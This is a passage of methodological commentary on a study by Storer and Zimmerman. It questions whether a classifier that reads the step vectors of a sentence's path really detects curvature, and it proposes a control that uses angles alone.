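The shuffle keeps every step vector intact, including any information about the word just added. The classifier failed after the shuffle, so it needed the order of the steps, but it could have used that order to detect something other than curvature. The unambiguous sentences often contain an extra word such as "that", and the classifier could have learned what kind of step usually comes before or after it. Storer and Zimmerman suspect that the classifier relies on the jagged shape of the path, but acknowledge that they have not shown this. They could train a classifier on the angles alone, which contain the shape of the path but not its direction, and test it on sentence pairs whose two versions have the same number of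 words.
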